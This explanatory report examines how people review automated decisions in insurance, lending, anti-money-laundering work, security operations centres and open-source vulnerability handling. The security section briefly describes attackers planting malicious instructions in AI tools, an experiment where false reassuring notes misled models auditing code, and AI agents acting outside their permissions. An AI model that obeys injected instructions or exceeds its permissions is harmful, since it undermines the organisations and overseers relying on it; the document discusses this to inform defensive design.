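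Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the team that developed PxDx, objects that manual review would require many more doctors and add to the cost of medicine. His objection is reasonable when the answer is obvious. If a patient's plan excludes cosmetic chemical peels and the bill is plainly for one, spending ten minutes on the medical record would achieve nothing. A fixed minimum review time might also be too short for a complicated operation, and a doctor could meet it by leaving the file open without reading it.

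A better rule would specify what the doctor must examine before refusing care, as SB 1120 begins to do. Regulators would need insurers' records of how long doctors spent on reviews and which files they opened to enforce it. WISeR's published rules give companies three days to decide but set no minimum time a clinician must spend on a refusal.

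## What do credit analysts and financial-crime investigators add to a model's output?

American health insurers usually let software approve requests on its own but leave refusals to people. Many lenders use software for both, automatically approving applicants with good enough scores and refusing those with poor enough scores. A credit analyst decides the remaining cases, mainly by supplying information that the model lacks. Banks also employ investigators to look into alerts about possible fraud or money laundering, and these investigators spend most of the day dismissing false alarms.

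### How a lender picks the cases for an analyst

dotData's *Automated Loan Decisioning*, a blog post from a software vendor, describes three queues. Applicants with high credit scores and low debts relative to their income go into a green queue for automatic approval. Applications that break certain fixed rules go into a red queue for automatic refusal. The yellow queue holds the "maybes", which wait for an underwriter, the employee who decides whether to lend and on what terms. (In the EU, the automatic answers can count as solely automated decisions, and after the SCHUFA ruling the score itself sometimes does too.)

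A lender can work out where its cut-offs belong from what it stands to gain and lose. If p is the probability that the borrower defaults, G the profit on a loan that the borrower repays and L the loss on one that the borrower does not, lending is worthwhile when (1 − p)G is greater than pL. This means that the lender should approve if

p < G / (G + L)

Suppose a loan earns $4,000 if the borrower repays and loses $25,000 if they default. The break-even probability of default is then 4,000/29,000, or about 13.8 per cent.

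If its estimates were perfect and it had no analysts, the lender would need only that one cut-off. It adds a referral band around the cut-off because an analyst might learn something that changes the decision. For an applicant with a 2 per cent chance of default, the analyst would have to find something that made the risk about seven times higher, which will rarely happen. At 12 or 18 per cent, a single fact could be enough. This lender might therefore automatically approve applicants below 8 per cent and refuse those above 25 per cent, and refer everyone in between to an analyst.

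The width of the band also depends on what analysts cost. dotData says underwriting a car loan by hand costs $40 to $70 and most underwriters can process 80 to 120 applications a month. In a month of 160 working hours, that is 80 minutes to two hours per application. dotData sells an alternative to manual review, so it has an interest in making manual review look slow. Even so, an underwriter with an hour per file has far more time to assess a case than a doctor who allegedly signed refusals in about a second.

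### One referred application

Suppose a joinery business applies to this lender for $50,000. The model estimates an 18 per cent chance of default, mainly because sales fell by a third last year and a supplier has sued the business. On those figures, the lender would expect to lose $1,220 by approving the loan.

The analyst calls the owner, who says that the workshop flooded and closed for three months, that the supplier has settled, and that a hotel chain has ordered furniture for the coming year. Because the owner wants a loan and these claims are unverified, the analyst asks for the insurer's letter, the settlement, the hotel's contract and recent bank statements. If the documents convince the analyst that the chance of default is nearer 10 per cent, the lender can expect to earn $1,100.

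*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar procedure at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company's AI analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, for how long and at what interest rate. A loan officer then meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who took the application. The officer makes the final decision and files a report on it.

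In the joinery case, the analyst could easily count the same evidence twice. The 18 per cent already reflects the fall in sales, so marking the business down for it again makes the estimate worse. The conversation is useful because it gives the analyst the reason for the fall, which the model did not have.

The file should therefore record, along with the decision, the original score and the factors behind it, what the analyst learned that was not in the model's inputs, the documents that support that information, and who approved the final amount. A reader could then tell a year later whether the analyst had a reason for the decision or only a favorable impression of the owner.

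### Approvals against the score and refusals despite it

Lenders call an approval below the cut-off a low-side override and a refusal above it a high-side override. If the software refers an application without recommending a decision, there is strictly nothing to override, but the lender can still record which side of the break-even point the application fell on.

Suppose analysts review 1,000 referred applications. They approve 90 of the 600 that would have been refused on the score alone, and refuse 60 of the 400 that would have been approved. The low-side and high-side override rates are both 15 per cent, but the lender can properly check only the 90 approvals. If nine of those borrowers default, their default rate is 10 per cent, below the break-even rate of 13.8 per cent. The analysts seem to have chosen well, although with so few loans the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from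 about 5 to 18 per cent.

For the 60 refused applicants, the lender can only look for those who borrowed elsewhere and check their later credit records. Some will not have borrowed at all, and those who did may have borrowed on different terms.

American bank regulators treated override records as evidence about the model as well as the analysts. Their 2011 guidance told banks to examine the reasons for overrides and track how the overridden decisions turned out. If overrides were frequent, or consistently improved on the model, the bank had reason to rebuild it. For instance, if joiners keep explaining that a flood closed their workshop, the lender could start asking every applicant about temporary closures and add the answers to the model's inputs.

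### Do analysts improve on the score?

HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. This is the usual argument for a referral band, but the largest experiment on the subject provides evidence against it.

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied a large car lender that randomly assigned 140,000 applications to human underwriters or to an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2 per cent more profit and defaulted 6.8 per cent less often, even though they carried higher interest rates. According to the published abstract, the underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on riskier and more complex ones, which a lender would normally refer to a person.

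The gap was also wider at thresholds where underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's. Chen and colleagues explain that underwriters had an incentive to offer car loans too cheaply to win the business. Some of the algorithm's advantage may therefore have come from the underwriters' incentive to make sales. The experiment also compared underwriters with the algorithm, so it does not show what underwriters would have added if they had started with the algorithm's answer.

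Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, came closer to testing that. They worked with 428 suppliers that gave trade credit, meaning they let business customers pay for goods later. All of the suppliers used Credit2B, a platform whose neural network predicted whether each customer would pay on time and recommended a credit limit. At the end of November 2018, the researchers gave a random half of the suppliers a slider that could raise or lower the recommended limit, with instructions to use it to add their expertise and private information.

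These lenders moved 18 per cent further from the recommendations than the lenders without the slider. They cut many customers' credit by a little and raised a smaller number by a lot, without lending more overall. Over the next two months, payment defaults fell by 13 per cent more in their portfolios than in the control group's, and fewer of their customers' debts went to collection agencies.

All of the improvement came from lending to private companies that had no Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn account. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones that used social media. The model apparently already had enough information about those customers. Lenders were also more likely to have written comments about the customers whose credit they changed most, which suggests that they were using what they knew about them. For example, one customer had promised to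 pay eventually because the supplier had given it generous terms from the start.

The experiment has several limits as evidence for banks. A "default" meant a bill up to 30 days late, which is much milder than failing to repay a bank loan. The researchers followed the lenders for only two months. Costello sits on the advisory board of the company that runs Credit2B. Most importantly, the control group also had discretion, since the credit lenders extended differed from the recommended limit by 62 per cent on average. The experiment therefore compared people with some discretion to people with more, and did not test a machine working alone.

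Credit2B also did not save the slider adjustments, so the researchers had to infer them from the amounts lent. Many of the lenders had to include a Credit2B report in the file for each approval, and moving the slider changed the limit shown in that report. A lender that kept only the changed report would have had correct paperwork but could not have counted its overrides.

The two experiments are easier to reconcile if complexity and missing information are separate problems. A car loan may be complex because dozens of recorded facts interact, and algorithms are good at weighing such facts. A small company may have a short, simple record that leaves out what its supplier knows about it. *Rise of the Machines* itself cites earlier research showing that human underwriters can review more nuanced information when a credit file is thin. A lender would probably get more from its analysts by sending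 them applicants about whom the model has little data, and letting the model decide some of the borderline cases where it has plenty.

Chen and colleagues looked at whether loan officers who review an AI's recommendations add to profit. The Chinese lender in their study let its AI decide on loan applications alone from 2021 until mid-2023. A legal cap on interest rates then prevented the lender from charging risky borrowers enough to cover the risk, and the AI refused so many applications that the company could not grow, so it hired loan officers to make the final decisions.

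For each loan approved in 2024, the researchers compared the profit under the officer's terms with the estimated profit under the AI's terms. On average, the officers reduced profit by about 0.5 per cent of the amount lent. The median effect was almost exactly zero, and officers improved on the AI in 52 per cent of cases. Some officers did much better than the AI and others much worse, so the researchers examined when officers helped.

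| What the researchers looked at | Examples | Effect on the officer's contribution, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Information the AI lacked | Explanations of lawsuits, family support, supply chains, referrals | +0.03 to +0.13 |
| Conflicts of interest | Personal ties, falling behind colleagues, Friday targets | −0.09 to −0.16 |
| Complicated applications | Debts to other lenders, an unfamiliar industry | −0.10 to −0.21 |
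| Fatigue | Peak hours, the half hour before dinner | −0.04 to −0.06 |

None of these effects is large, and they are correlations, so complicated loans might go wrong more often whoever sets the terms. But the pattern fits the two experiments, because the officers did better when they had information to add and worse when they had to process a lot of it.

The AI had recommended refusing 61 per cent of the loans that officers approved. This figure leaves out the applications that officers refused, so it is not an override rate, but it shows that officers were not simply rubber-stamping the AI's recommendations. On average, their disagreements with the AI made almost no difference to profit. Their refusals may have prevented other losses, but a study of approved loans cannot detect them.

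In July 2024, the company began explicitly counting defaults on the previous year's loans when it evaluated officers. Afterwards, the officers' private information improved profits more, and most of the conflicts of interest did less harm. But complicated applications and fatigue did more harm, perhaps because officers who worried about defaults had more to think about in each case.

A lender may also want analysts in case conditions change suddenly, since training data from ordinary years doesn't cover a pandemic. Khoei's *When Models Fail* explores this as a reason car lenders still vary so much in how far they automate, even within the same company.

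### Does discretion bring back bias?

Analysts who are free to depart from a score may do so for bad reasons as well as good ones. An analyst may treat two applicants with identical finances differently because of the time of day or because one of them went to the analyst's old school. Automated scoring can also discriminate, but it applies the same rule to both applicants.

Chen's results partly support this objection. Officers contributed less to profit when they had personal connections with the borrower or with the colleague who brought in the application. The researchers had expected such ties to make officers more lenient.

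Consistency is harder to assess. In Costello's experiment, lenders often adjusted the same customer's limit in the same month by very different amounts. The researchers took this as a sign that each lender knew something different about the customer, but guessing would produce the same pattern. The better payment record among little-known companies supports the researchers' explanation for that group, but there is no such evidence for other companies.

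In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, described earlier, having professionals check a discriminatory AI did not make decisions fairer, which weakens one possible reason for keeping analysts. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. According to EU Policy Lab (2025), the fair AI did reduce gender bias, but participants' existing prejudices still influenced their decisions.

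A field experiment by Tian Lu and others had a more hopeful result. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu says that loan officers made fairer and more accurate decisions when the researchers encouraged them to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically. Perhaps the JRC's participants were able to notice unfair advice but had no particular reason to look for it.

The evidence on private information is good evidence against the claim that discretion only makes lending less accurate. It is much weaker evidence that discretion is fair, because Costello and Chen measured payments and profits, not how lenders treated different groups. Some useful private information could even make lending less fair. For example, Chen and colleagues counted a recommendation from an existing client as soft information. Such a recommendation may well help predict repayment, but it favours people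 who already know the lender's clients over outsiders with equally sound businesses.

A lender can look for this problem by comparing low-side overrides between groups. If analysts approve 20 per cent of men who score below the cut-off and 10 per cent of women with similar scores, they should have to explain the difference. In the United States, however, lenders generally may not ask applicants their race or sex except for mortgages and a few other purposes, so many cannot make the comparison directly.

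### Investigating fraud and money-laundering alerts

A credit analyst usually deals with an applicant who wants to provide information, while a financial-crime investigator works from an alert about a customer who may not know they are under review and may lie if asked.

Software for detecting card and payment fraud often has to block a suspicious payment before a person can review it. An investigator or the customer confirms afterwards whether the payment was genuine. Checks for money laundering are generally slower. Software flags patterns such as a rarely used account that receives money from 30 strangers and sends it abroad the same day. A junior investigator reads the alert and either closes it or passes it to a colleague, who examines the customer's history, the other accounts involved and any explanation on file.

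Banks and software suppliers often say that 90 per cent or more of money-laundering alerts are false. That is hard to verify, because banks seldom find out whether a customer they reported was a criminal. But a high figure is likely when crime is rare, even if the software seldom flags innocent customers. Suppose a bank monitors a million accounts, of which 500 launder money. Its software flags 80 per cent of the launderers and 0.5 per cent of everyone else. This produces 400 genuine alerts and about 5,000 false ones, so about 93 per cent of the alerts are false.

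Investigators in this bank would be right to close nearly every alert, which gives them little practice at noticing the exceptions. They also never see the 100 launderers the software missed. A bank that raises the alert threshold to reduce its investigators' workload will get fewer false alerts but miss more launderers.

If suspicion remains, someone must decide whether to report it to the authorities. In Britain, bank employees pass their suspicions to a nominated officer at the bank, who decides whether to send a report to the National Crime Agency. American banks file suspicious activity reports with the Treasury, normally within 30 days of detecting the facts behind them. A report does not establish guilt, and in the United States it does not by itself freeze the account. The bank may separately hold a payment or close an account, and authorities can obtain orders to freeze money. A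 bank that finds it is holding a sanctioned person's money, however, must generally freeze it at once.

Customers are a weak safeguard against mistakes in financial-crime investigations. Banks are generally not allowed to reveal that they have filed a report, and British law makes it a crime to tip off the subject in a way likely to harm an investigation. Someone with a frozen account may therefore get no useful reason for the freeze and not know which payment to explain. An applicant refused a loan, by contrast, can at least point out that the income figure is wrong.

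AI agents can now do much of the investigator's work. An agent could gather the account history, compare it with the alert and recommend closing the case. The bank can have an investigator approve each closure, or let the agent close alerts itself and have a person check a sample later.

Sampling can easily miss the errors that matter. If the agent in the bank above closes 5,000 alerts, 40 of which were genuine, it has dismissed a tenth of the launderers that the software flagged, yet more than 99 per cent of its closures are correct. A supervisor who checks 100 closures at random has about a 45 per cent chance of seeing none of the 40. To be 95 per cent sure of seeing at least one, the supervisor would have to check about 360, and would also have to recognise it as a mistake.

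AI agents can also write the narrative, the part of a report that explains what the customer did and why it looks suspicious. Police may rely on it to decide which reports to pursue. An investigator who only approves the agent's draft doesn't have to put the events in order, and so loses an opportunity to notice a missing payment or a second account in a relative's name.

Automating the narratives could also increase the number of reports a bank sends. A bank risks a penalty for failing to report a launderer and very little for reporting an innocent customer, so it has an incentive to report whenever it is in doubt. Each report takes an hour or more to write, which discourages this a little. If an agent does the writing, the police could receive many more reports without learning about more crime.

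### What supervisors ask for

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives lenders 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of their decision. If they refuse credit, they must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

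The official commentary on Regulation B covers applications in a referral band, which the score neither approves nor refuses. If an analyst then refuses the application, the reasons given must come from both the score and the analyst's assessment. The analyst needs to know which factors lowered the score, and the lender needs an accurate record of what the analyst added. If the joinery business had been refused because it could not produce the hotel's contract, "insufficient score" would not be a lawful explanation, and "the analyst was not convinced" would be little better.

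The rules on the models themselves have become looser. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced both the 2011 guidance and a 2021 statement about the models that banks use against money laundering. Two other bank regulators adopted the same text. The regulators expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

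Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, as saying that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise banks for failing to follow it. KPMG says supervisors can still criticise a bank for managing models poorly when this is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. So a bank that stopped recording overrides would be unlikely to be criticised for that alone.

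The new guidance also covers AI models other than generative and agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026). In a bank's financial-crime department, it therefore applies to the statistical model that raises an alert but not to the agent that closes it. The exclusion is strange because the agent is newer and makes the more consequential choice. The bank is legally required to report suspicions in either case. The regulators say they plan to ask for information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

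Singapore has gone further in asking for human oversight. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted on guidelines for AI risk in November 2025 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all kinds of AI. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports that AI used for credit decisions or insurance underwriting will need stricter scrutiny and stronger controls than a tool for proofreading emails. Lenders must also keep an inventory of their AI systems that names the people accountable for them, and remain responsible for software they buy.

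The draft, as Mondaq summarises it, called for human oversight to take account of reviewers' automation bias and decision fatigue, and for institutions to document when people intervene. These provisions could prevent problems like Chen's tired loan officers and Credit2B's unsaved adjustments.

According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026), the Monetary Authority of Singapore's (MAS) expectations for financial institutions on governance and on identifying AI risks apply from October 2027. The remaining expectations, including those on human oversight of individual systems, apply from October 2028. MAS will consult again in 2027 on what further guidance is needed on AI agents.

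## What do security staff approve, and when is there too little time to ask them?

Security staff may have only minutes to decide whether to disconnect a computer, because an intruder can use the wait to reach other machines. Reviews in finance are often less urgent, and a lender usually loses little by leaving a loan application until the next day. Security staff also review less urgent work, such as AI-written reports of software flaws and the fixes for them.

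Many large organisations watch their networks from a security operations centre (SOC), which they run themselves or outsource. Software records logins, emails and network traffic, and raises an alert when something looks suspicious. Junior analysts close the false alerts and pass the rest to more experienced colleagues. If an attack seems real, someone authorises containment, such as isolating a machine or disabling an account.

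### One stolen password

Suppose a payroll clerk logs in from Leeds at 9:00, and at 9:20 someone logs in to the same account from Singapore. Security teams call this an "impossible traveller" alert, because nobody could have made the journey in that time.

An AI assistant checks whether the clerk has used the account from Singapore before and whether the company's network software could have made the login appear to come from there. It finds no innocent explanation and recommends escalating the alert. An analyst reads the logs and phones the clerk, who is still in Leeds. By then, the stranger is trying to connect to the payroll server.

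| Step | What software can do | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Apply a fixed rule and raise the alert | Which rules to use, in advance |
| Triage | Gather logs, compare past alerts, recommend an answer | Whether to close or escalate the alert |
| Investigation | Write database searches, explain unfamiliar logs | What happened |
| Disabling the clerk's account | Do it immediately | Whether to approve it, unless the company has authorised it in advance |
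| Isolating the payroll server | Prepare the command | Whether stopping payroll is worth it |
| Incident report | Write a draft | Whether the draft is right |

SOCs divide work between analysts and AI in different ways. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. One multinational company already used a language model to sort impossible-traveller alerts, and another SOC used one to write reports. Most participants wanted AI to assist analysts, not replace them, and they generally thought it was not yet ready to analyse incidents.

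That caution may already be partly out of date, since the interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026. But some participants' complaints were about missing information, which a better model would not necessarily fix. One manager's AI kept flagging the company's nightly backups as possible data theft because nobody had told it about them.

### Too many alerts

Alert fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from handling a constant stream of mostly false alerts, is an old problem in security. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, cites a 2022 study called *99% False Positives*. That study was based on analysts' perspectives, so the 99% in its title is not a measured error rate for the industry. Thurner and colleagues also cite earlier research in which practitioners did not consider false alarms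 their main problem.

Still, where attacks are rare, most alerts are likely to be false, as with the money-laundering alerts described earlier. Security chiefs told Thurner and colleagues that their systems trigger billions of alerts a day. They were presumably counting automatic signals that no analyst sees, but the volume is why they consider automation unavoidable.

Human review can remove most false alarms, but analysts also wrongly dismiss some real attacks. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a security operations centre (SOC) whose analysts correctly identify 90 per cent of real attacks. If the SOC faces 100 attacks and 10,000 harmless events, and analysts have time to review only a small share of the alerts, it acts on about 97 attacks and 1,260 false alarms. If they review every alert, it acts on about 88 attacks and 70 false alarms.

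These figures come from a model, not a working SOC, and the extra missed attacks follow directly from the accuracy it assumes for analysts. The calculation is useful mainly as a warning to managers who judge review by how many false alarms it removes.

AI triage changes which mistakes analysts worry about. A security chief in Thurner's study described the change as going "from chasing ghosts to missed attacks". If software wrongly escalates an alert, an analyst wastes some time, but an alert it wrongly closes may never be looked at again.

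Most participants therefore wanted AI to raise an alarm when in doubt and leave the final check to people. This is sensible for a single alert, but across thousands it would bring back the alert fatigue that the AI was supposed to relieve.

### Do analysts want evidence or an answer?

The largest study of analysts' behaviour suggests that they mostly use language models to understand evidence. Singh and colleagues examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts in one SOC made over ten months. According to *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), the analysts used the models to make sense of technical data and improve their writing, but made the decisions themselves. Thurner and colleagues report that 31 per cent of the queries involved understanding a command. For example, an analyst might paste in a line of code from an infected laptop and ask what it does.

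A model's explanation of an alert can determine what the analyst does, even if the model doesn't recommend an action. For example, if the explanation describes a malicious command as a routine software update, the analyst will probably close the alert.

Many practitioners in Thurner's study wanted AI to show its reasoning and sources so they could check its conclusions. Others warned that the sources are not always reliable and that a model can give plausible reasons for a wrong answer.

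There is much less evidence on whether AI makes analysts more accurate. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries written by AI alone often left out critical details or got facts wrong, while analysts working with AI wrote more readable and consistent summaries with less effort. These results are about incident summaries, not decisions about whether an alert is real. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few experiments have examined how signals such as a model's stated confidence affect whether analysts escalate alerts.

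Good experiences with AI can also lead people to check its output less. A manager in Thurner's study described how people start to trust a model in daily life, find that it works in security too, skip one review because it is easier, and then keep skipping them. A few participants admitted that they did not always verify AI output, and the true number may be higher because people tend to understate such lapses in interviews.

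Participants also disagreed about who benefits from AI. Many thought it most useful to junior staff, but some said that only experts can reliably spot its mistakes. If a SOC gives AI to its newest analysts so that it can employ fewer senior ones, it may lose the people who could check the AI's output.

### Twenty-nine minutes

CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, reports that criminals took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to move from the first system they entered to another, which it calls the breakout time. This was 65 per cent faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest took 27 seconds. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) reports that attackers in another intrusion began taking data within four minutes of getting in.

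In the payroll example, suppose the alert appears two minutes after the stranger logs in and waits ten minutes in the queue. The analyst takes 12 minutes to investigate, and the shift manager takes another eight to approve disabling the account. The company therefore shuts the stranger out 32 minutes after the login. That would have been fast enough to stop an average attacker in 2024, but it is three minutes too slow for an average attacker in 2025.

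CrowdStrike sells security software, so it benefits if customers think people are too slow. Its 29-minute average also doesn't show how many attackers took much longer, and approval might still have stopped those. But no realistic approval process would stop an attacker who needs 27 seconds.

Whether to act before asking also depends on the cost of being wrong, and the break-even point works much as it does for a loan. Let p be the probability that the alert is genuine, D the expected extra damage from waiting for approval, and W the cost of containing a harmless event. If the person would always decide correctly, acting immediately is better when

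p > W / (W + D)

Suppose waiting costs the company £20,000 on average if the attack is real. Wrongly disabling the clerk's account costs £100 in lost work, so the company should disable it immediately if there is more than about a 0.5 per cent chance that the alert is genuine. Wrongly isolating the payroll server costs £60,000 because thousands of people are paid late, so the company should isolate it without asking only if the chance is above 75 per cent. An alert with a 10 per cent chance of being genuine would justify disabling the account automatically, but not isolating the server.

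In practice, an intruder on the server could probably do more damage, which would lower the second threshold. The reviewer would also make some mistakes, which weakens the case for waiting.

Practitioners disagree about how much harm a mistaken response to an alert does. One analyst in Thurner's study said that accidentally locking an account matters little because an administrator can unlock it the next day. That is true for most office workers, but not for a nurse who needs a patient's records at night. Another participant worried about software that isolates a critical server or blocks a business partner's website. A company therefore needs separate rules for different accounts and machines, even if they raise the same kind of alert.

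### Approving the action in advance

Instead of making every action wait in a queue for a person's approval, an organisation can authorise a range of actions in advance. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) calls this range an "action envelope". The software takes actions within the envelope under human-on-the-loop supervision, and the supervisor later checks a sample of them. Any other action waits for approval or is unavailable to the software.

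The payroll company might let its software disable up to five ordinary accounts an hour, each for 60 minutes unless an analyst extends the block. It might forbid the software to disable administrators' accounts, isolate servers or delete files. The hourly limit caps the damage if a faulty rule treats every employee as an intruder.

Ghanem proposes five criteria for deciding how much freedom the software should have:

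- how much harm a wrong action would do
- whether someone can undo it, and how quickly
- whether there is enough time for a competent person to review it
- whether an independent check can show that the action is right
- whether an attacker could influence the information behind it

He considers the ability to undo the action the most important of these, and applies the criteria to common security tasks.

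| Action | Most freedom Ghanem would allow |
|---|---|
| Adding information to alerts and ranking them | The software acts alone |
| Blocking a source of traffic, with automatic expiry | The software acts, and a person can stop it |
| Isolating a machine in live use | The same, if the organisation has tested automatic restoration; otherwise, a person approves first |
| Interpreting odd behaviour when an attacker may have shaped the system's idea of "normal" | The software advises, and a person decides |
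| Retraining the detection model | The person accountable for the system signs off |

Ghanem proposes this framework but reports no experiment that tests it. He also describes it inconsistently. In his discussion of speed, he says that actions inside the envelope are defined by being reversible, but his formal rule would also let software take an urgent, irreversible action if a good independent check existed. The stricter version is better for containment, because a usually reliable check can still miss a mistake that can't be undone, such as wiping the wrong disk.

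An action described as reversible can also do lasting harm. An analyst can reconnect a laptop in seconds, but its user may already have missed a sale. A company should therefore ask how much harm an action could do before someone reverses it, and who would be available to reverse it overnight.

### The case for removing approval

The argument for letting software act alone is strongest when an attack will succeed before anyone can answer a request for approval, because waiting for an answer then has the same effect as not acting. Ghanem predicts that, when volumes are high, people would catch more errors by checking a sample of the software's actions than by approving each one, but nobody has yet tested this directly.

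He also cites the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by an American defence research agency, to show what AI can do unaided. The rules prohibited human involvement. The systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in software, and produced acceptable fixes for 68 per cent of those they found. This is impressive, but finding flaws in code differs from shutting down parts of a working company, because no customers lost service if a system in the competition suggested a bad fix.

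Speed is a weaker reason to automate actions that nobody can undo. If wiping a server might destroy the only copy of a company's records, doing it by mistake could be worse than the attack. Ghanem would prevent the software from taking such an action even when there is no time to get approval. Organisations that follow this advice will sometimes suffer damage that faster action would have prevented.

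Attackers can also manipulate the information the software relies on. If accounts lock automatically after several failed logins, an outsider can use that defence to lock out employees by repeatedly entering wrong passwords. CrowdStrike reports that in 2025 attackers put malicious instructions into generative AI tools at more than 90 organisations, though its figure is not limited to security tools.

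False reassurance may be harder to resist than a false alarm. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how language models judge code when they also receive notes from another program that analyses it. Across 16,572 audits, true notes barely improved the models' accuracy. False notes saying the code was safe cut detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes. False warnings never significantly reduced accuracy, and the models disputed them much more often.

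This experiment used code, not live intrusions, but it suggests that a SOC should be especially careful about letting AI close an alert when another tool has called it harmless. Liu and Gao found a partial remedy. When one model checked each claim separately and then saw which ones had failed, its accuracy when given false reassurances rose by 12 points. A second model's gain was smaller and not statistically significant.

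Adding a person does not solve the problem if that person reads only the AI's summary of the manipulated information. The analyst in the payroll example learned something new by phoning the clerk, and an intruder who controlled the account could not easily have prevented that call. AI agents also sometimes act outside their permissions, so organisations need technical limits that the agents cannot change.

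### Who checks the flaws that AI finds?

Security staff usually have more time to review a newly discovered software flaw than to stop an intruder, but they may have far more flaws to review. Someone must decide whether each reported flaw is real, whether an attacker could use it and how to fix it. In open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, maintainers do this work, and many of them are volunteers.

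The best-documented case is curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations. LWN's *Stenberg: The end of the curl bug-bounty program* says the project began paying for reports of security flaws in April 2019. By 2025 it was receiving many worthless reports written by AI. In the slides for his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, gives the example of a report that named a nonexistent function and described a crash that never happened.

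LWN also reports that Stenberg first asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also banned people, but they could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. The project stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026.

The poor reports then largely disappeared, but the workload grew. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. He said 15 to 16 per cent described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the flood of AI reports. By May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post quoted by Willison (2026). The project stopped accepting security reports in July to give its maintainers a rest, and resumed on 3 August.

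Ending the payments probably discouraged people who were hoping for easy money, but AI models also improved that spring, so it is impossible to tell from curl's experience how much each change contributed. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg says that AI played some part in all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months. If curl now banned AI-assisted reports, it would receive almost no reports, and its users would be exposed to real vulnerabilities that nobody had fixed.

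In November, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once from a scanning service run by Anthropic, an AI developer. The project had asked to take part. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes what the maintainers decided:

| Maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| A vulnerability | 5 |
| An ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner identified a problem in 41 of its 45 reports, but the maintainers rejected its claim of a vulnerability in 40 of the 45, an override rate of 89 per cent. This is partly because curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.

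The check mattered because the completely wrong report described the problem backwards, and its proposed change would have created the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

Better reports can take longer to review than bad ones. According to Stenberg's slides, each report takes hours to days to assess. If one report arrives every day and each takes only four hours, a project needs 28 hours of expert work a week before anyone fixes anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* gives similar evidence from OpenSSL, which makes widely used encryption software. OpenSSL's security address received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70 a month. Of just over 400 vulnerability reports in 12 months, 43 led to a published vulnerability. It is often harder to show that an attacker cannot exploit a flaw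 than to show that they can.

Researchers who use the same AI tools also find the same flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" in May because of duplicate reports. On 1 October, Google stopped accepting submissions to its reward programme for open-source flaws after a rise in invalid reports, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*. In the same article, an IBM executive forecasts that about 66,000 vulnerabilities will be published in 2026, four times as many as seven years earlier.

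One response is to let more people help. Since 26 October, curl has asked researchers to report less serious vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can comment or propose a fix. Public reports also give attackers earlier notice, so the project still handles serious vulnerabilities privately.

### Checking before the maintainer has to

AI developers can take on some of this work by validating findings before they send them. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026), Wolf and Cochran describe a trial by Microsoft and its code-hosting company, GitHub. An AI system scanned six open-source projects and produced 9,791 possible problems, according to the Czech news site volny.centrum.cz. After software and people had removed duplicates and weak findings, the maintainers received 99 reports, about 1 per cent of the original number.

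The Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒 (2026) reports that seven Microsoft researchers tested the remaining findings by hand and worked out a fix for each, spending about two days on each project. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the reported flaws and released 14 of the fixes to users. One maintainer said an ordinary report took 30 to 60 minutes just to read and understand.

This is much better for maintainers than receiving thousands of raw findings, but the published totals do not show how many real vulnerabilities the researchers discarded along with the false ones.

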